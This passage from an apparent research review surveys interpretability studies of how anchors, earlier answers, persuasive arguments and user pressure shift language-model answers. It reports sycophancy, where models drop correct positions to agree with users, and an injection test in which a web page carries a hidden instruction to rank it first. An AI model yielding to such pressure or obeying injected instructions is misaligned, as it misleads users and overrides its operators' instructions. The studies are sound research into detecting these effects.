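Ablation replaces the activation *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u* − *m*)*u*, where *h* · *u* measures how far the activation extends along the direction *u*, and *m* is a reference value, usually an average over ordinary text. With *u* = (1, 0) and *m* = 1, the activation (3, 4) becomes (1, 4), so the first number moves to its reference value and the second is unchanged. After ablation, two prompts no longer differ along this direction, so if their answers still differ, the model must be using something else. Ablation can therefore test whether the information is necessary more precisely than rewriting the prompt can.

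### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong used all three methods to study how a planted first answer affects the answer to a second question. The study covers 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The questions concern 120 subjects, divided equally among activities, foods, animals and social groups such as lawyers. Each subject has six yes/no questions, and asking every pair in both orders gives 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in total.

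The system prompt tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong calls the effect of the first answer on the second the coupling:

$$\text{coupling} = \text{log-odds}(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first is Yes}) - \text{log-odds}(\text{second answer} \mid \text{first is No})$$

A first Yes makes a second Yes more likely if the coupling is positive and less likely if it is negative.

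To find where the model stores the first answer, Armstrong subtracted the activation at a planted No from the activation at a planted Yes, then averaged these differences over many questions to get one shared direction per model. Armstrong ablated this direction across a band of layers and tested the result on subjects not used to choose it. At most 17 percent of the coupling remained in any model, even when Armstrong split the pairs by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction in the instruction-tuned models left 75 to 106 percent of the coupling.

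Armstrong also pushed activations a fixed distance toward the Yes side of the direction and recorded the answer to the second question. For many questions, this made a Yes less likely. The last column of the table gives the percentage of questions where this happened.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Coupling left after ablation | Questions with reversed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 6% | 0% |
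| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 10% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | −3% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | −15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 3% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 2% | 88% |

The three Qwen3-4B models share the same base, so their differences come from later training. In Qwen2.5-7B, the only other matched pair, reversed responses also became more common after instruction tuning, rising from 21 to 43 percent of questions.

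The direction is probably not a dedicated record of what the model has said, because ablating it also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Leaving the first token of the prompt unablated, since its activations are often unusually large, reduced the side effects. With that change, 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models switched their answers on no more than 10 percent of single questions, but Qwen3-4B still switched on 34 percent and Qwen3-1.7B on 40 percent. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a general tendency to answer yes or no. The first answer may influence the second by shifting that tendency.

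#### Which explanation fits

If a model were simply repeating a word, a first Yes would always make a second Yes more likely. Qwen3-0.6B fits this pattern, and changing its first answer moves the probability of a second Yes by 71 percentage points on average. The three base models also tend to fit it. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely in fewer than half of the pairs, which repetition cannot explain.

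Coherence predicts that the sign of the coupling depends on how the questions relate. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit will probably deny that it is a vegetable, while someone who calls lawyers honest will probably also call them trustworthy. Armstrong found some support for this. The coupling tends to be more positive when the Yes-minus-No differences of two questions point in similar directions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model. Controlling for similarity in wording and in the model's state before it answers lowers the correlation to between 0.27 and 0.68. But this measure of how questions relate comes from the model itself. A stricter test would have people judge which answers fit together and compare their judgments with the signs of the couplings.

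Coherence alone cannot explain Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's context-sensitive answers. Five of the six questions about social groups are favourable, asking whether most members are honest, trustworthy, competent, respected and concerned about the public good. Coherence should produce a positive coupling between every two of these five questions, which account for 20 of the 30 ordered pairs. Since a quarter of the subjects are social groups, these couplings alone should make about 17 percent of all pairs positive. Only 12 percent are, so the model must sometimes have become less likely to call a group trustworthy after calling it honest.

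When Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with one that described the model as a helpful assistant, the share of positive pairs in this model rose from 12 to 81 percent. The relation between honesty and trustworthiness had not changed, so it can't explain the reversal. The words Yes and No don't seem to explain it either, because a survey with True and False as the answers gave 18 percent. In the five other models Armstrong compared, the same switch shifted the share by at most about 17 percentage points.

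Demand characteristics could explain the dependence on the system prompt. A survey prompt may suggest that a respondent should mix yes and no answers, whereas an assistant prompt may not. Under the assistant prompt, the similarity between questions still predicted which pairs had more positive couplings (a correlation of 0.60). This would make sense if coherence affected how the pairs ranked and the prompt shifted all the couplings by the same amount, leaving the ranking unchanged.

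Armstrong always used two questions about the same subject. A useful test would be to plant an answer about a different subject. If calling a tomato a fruit makes the model less likely to call lawyers honest, the cause is a tendency to vary its answers, because the two opinions are unrelated.

Some of the coupling may also be reasonable. People's opinions are correlated, so when a model plays a randomly selected adult, its first answer is evidence about that adult's other opinions. Survey data could show how large a shift this justifies.

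The experiment also doesn't show whether the model treats the first answer as its own. Armstrong inserted every first answer, so the model never produced one itself, and no condition attributed the answer to another speaker. That condition matters because, in Kumaran's experiment, the effect of an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed it to another model. If a user's Yes produced the same direction and the same coupling, self-consistency would not explain the result.

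### Where an anchor's influence travels

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman traced the effect of the irrelevant slot-machine number through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They used 100 questions with nine answer options. They measured the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option equal to the anchor. Both low and high anchors lowered this difference in all four models.

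They used attribution patching to rank individual components or the connections between them. To test a ranking, they ran the prompt without the anchor, kept only the top-ranked part of the model at its normal values, and replaced all other activations with those from the anchored prompt. They then calculated what share of the gap between the two prompts the retained part recovered, using the same kind of measure as above.

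Averaged over all sizes of the retained part, the best ranking of connections recovered 92 to 97 percent of the gap, while rankings of individual components recovered 36 to 71 percent. The anchor's influence therefore seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components.

The high averages make the effect look more concentrated than it is, because they include cases in which most of the model is kept. When only the top 5 percent of connections were kept, the method recovered 92 percent of the low-anchor gap in the base Qwen model but 41 percent in the instruction-tuned Llama model. For that Llama model, the outcome measure also correlates only weakly (0.18) with actual shifts in the answer when the anchor is high.

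Low and high anchors mostly act through the same connections in the model. About two thirds of the top 5 percent are the same for both, and a ranking made with one kind of anchor works almost as well for the other. Rankings transfer less reliably between versions of a model. When Owusu and colleagues applied the ranking from the instruction-tuned Qwen model to the base model, recovery of the low-anchor gap with the top 5 percent of connections fell from 92 to 29 percent.

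*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* reports an earlier attempt by Huang, Bie and colleagues to locate anchoring with activation patching. They tested eleven models on 60 questions that first asked for a comparison with the anchor and 40 that only mentioned an irrelevant number. They located the effect mainly in early layers and found that the tokens related to anchoring mattered less than they had expected.

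Owusu and colleagues found a similar pattern only in Llama, where the important connections start mostly in the first half of the network. In Qwen, these connections start in the middle and later layers. Early processing is therefore not a reliable sign of anchoring, so a researcher could not classify an unexplained shift by its depth alone.

The connections that carry the anchor's effect may not be specific to anchoring either. Any information that favours one answer option over another has to reach the place where the model chooses an option, so low and high anchors might share connections only because all such information uses them. A researcher could test this by replacing the slot machine with a reliable source that gives the same number. If the same connections carried the effect of that number, they would carry evidence as well as anchors.

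### Attention heads and persuasion

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe a mechanism of this general kind. They gave four models factual questions with four options, preceded by either an argument for a wrong option or a neutral sentence. The argument changed between 34 and 63 percent of initially correct answers, depending on the model, even with a system prompt instruction to put accuracy above agreement with the user.

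Sun and colleagues then patched each attention head's output from the neutral run into the persuaded run. One head stood out in three models, and two did in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They also patched these heads in a second task, where the model chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to rank it first. The table shows how much the patch raised the probability of the original answer.

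| Model | Heads patched | Factual questions | Choice of web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 47 points | 32 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 66 points | 27 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1 | 36 points | 21 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 2 together | 80 points | 48 points |

These figures cover only cases where the persuasive text changed the model's answer and the model clearly favoured one option both before and after. The heads may therefore explain less about weaker shifts.

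Each of these heads does little more than attend to an answer option and copy it toward the output. In Llama, replacing only the attention pattern, and not the copied content, recovered 42 of the 47 points. Attention heads in earlier layers respond to keywords in the argument, such as the name of the wrong answer, and change how strongly these later heads attend to that option.

The experiment doesn't isolate lexical priming, although keywords suggest it. The persuasive prompt names the wrong answer, argues for it, and adds "I'm sure you'll agree that this is the answer." The name could act as a prime, the last sentence is a demand cue, and the argument might serve as evidence when the model is uncertain. The neutral prompt contains none of these, so patching between the two prompts traces their combined effect through the model.

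Sun and colleagues also replaced the keywords with anonymous terms and left the rest of the text unchanged. This shows that the keywords matter, but replacing them also makes the argument weaker evidence, because it no longer names its conclusion. Mentioning the wrong answer in an irrelevant sentence, without an argument or a request to agree, would test priming directly.

An instruction hidden in a retrieved web page influences the choice through the same heads, which suggests that they are not specific to persuasion by a user. In Gemma, however, a different head had a larger effect on this task. If anchors and earlier answers also act through these heads, that would show only that they affect the same final choice. Evidence for separate mechanisms would have to come from earlier layers, before the cues affect that choice.

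### Two kinds of sycophancy

Sycophancy, one source of demand effects, may involve more than one process. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's opinion.

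The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish sycophantic replies from others using the model's activations. They trained each probe on one kind of sycophancy and tested it on the other. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Trained and tested on the same kind | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on factual |
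|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 and 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 and 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Opinion and factual sycophancy look much alike inside Gemma and quite different inside Llama. A probe shows only that information is present, so Baez and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations changes behaviour. For each kind of sycophancy, they computed a steering vector, the average difference between activations for sycophantic and other replies, and added it during a run. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by 19. In Gemma, each vector strongly affected both kinds.

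*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right, and praising the user correspond to separate sets of directions. The first two are useful for distinguishing demand effects from the use of context as evidence, since either can produce agreement and the answer alone may not show which one did.

The conversations used by Baez and colleagues may also involve a coherence effect. GPT-5-mini wrote the first exchange, including the assistant turn that states the original position. The tested model's reply counted as non-sycophantic only if it maintained that position, which appeared as the model's own. A direction that separates sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies could therefore represent deference to the user, abandonment of an earlier position, or both. Removing the first assistant turn, or attributing it to someone else,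 would show whether the steering vector has the same effect when the model has no earlier position to abandon.

The probes are also limited because they use activations from the end of the completed reply, when the text already shows whether the model agreed. An accurate probe may therefore be detecting words of agreement rather than the process that led the model to write them.

### Comparing the three effects in one model

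No published study seems to compare anchoring, demand characteristics and coherence maintenance inside the same model. Armstrong's work on earlier answers, the work on anchoring pathways and the work on sycophancy all include the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, but the three teams used different questions, answer formats and outcome measures. They also searched for different things (a shared direction, a ranking of connections and a steering vector). We therefore can't tell from their published results whether the effects share a mechanism.

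A direct comparison could use one set of questions with answers from 1 to 7 and introduce the same number in four ways. For the number 6, the prompts could say:

- that a slot machine stopped on 6 (anchoring)
- that the researchers expect an answer of 6 (demand)
- in the assistant turn, that the model's earlier answer was 6 (coherence)
- that a reliable source gives 6 (evidential use)

Each prompt would need a control with a different number in the same place. The coherence prompt would also need a version that attributes the earlier answer to another speaker in the same turn. A yes/no format would be less suitable because it can hide anchoring.

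The researcher would find a direction for each effect using half of the questions, then ablate each direction and measure all four effects on the other half. The percentages in this table are invented and show how much of each shift would remain if the mechanisms were separate.

| Direction ablated | Anchoring | Demand | Coherence | Evidential use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 10% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
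| Demand | 95% | 15% | 90% | 90% |
| Coherence | 90% | 95% | 10% | 95% |

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when it holds for two processes, each of which can fail while the other still works. Baez and colleagues applied the idea to their two kinds of sycophancy. If every ablation instead removed most of every shift, the directions would probably be part of how the model chooses answers in general. The column for evidential use is important because an ablation that also stops the model from using a reliable source has not isolated a bias.

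The ablations would need further controls. The researcher should also ablate random directions and check that answers to questions without an added number stay the same, since Armstrong's ablation sometimes changed such answers. The four prompts should produce shifts of similar size, because a larger shift makes its direction easier to find.

Szeider's four models are closed, so applying these methods to his result would first require an open-weight model that shows a similar drop after a reset. A researcher could run that model with the relief description and with a plain one, and patch activations from the plain run into the relief run at the tokens of the description, the tool call or the response. If patching the description in an early layer removed the drop, this would only confirm the result of rewriting it. Patching in later layers would be more informative, because by then the activations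 at the call and the response may encode the description's meaning. If patching the call alone removed the drop, the description's influence on the next rating would run through the record of the model's own action, as coherence maintenance requires.
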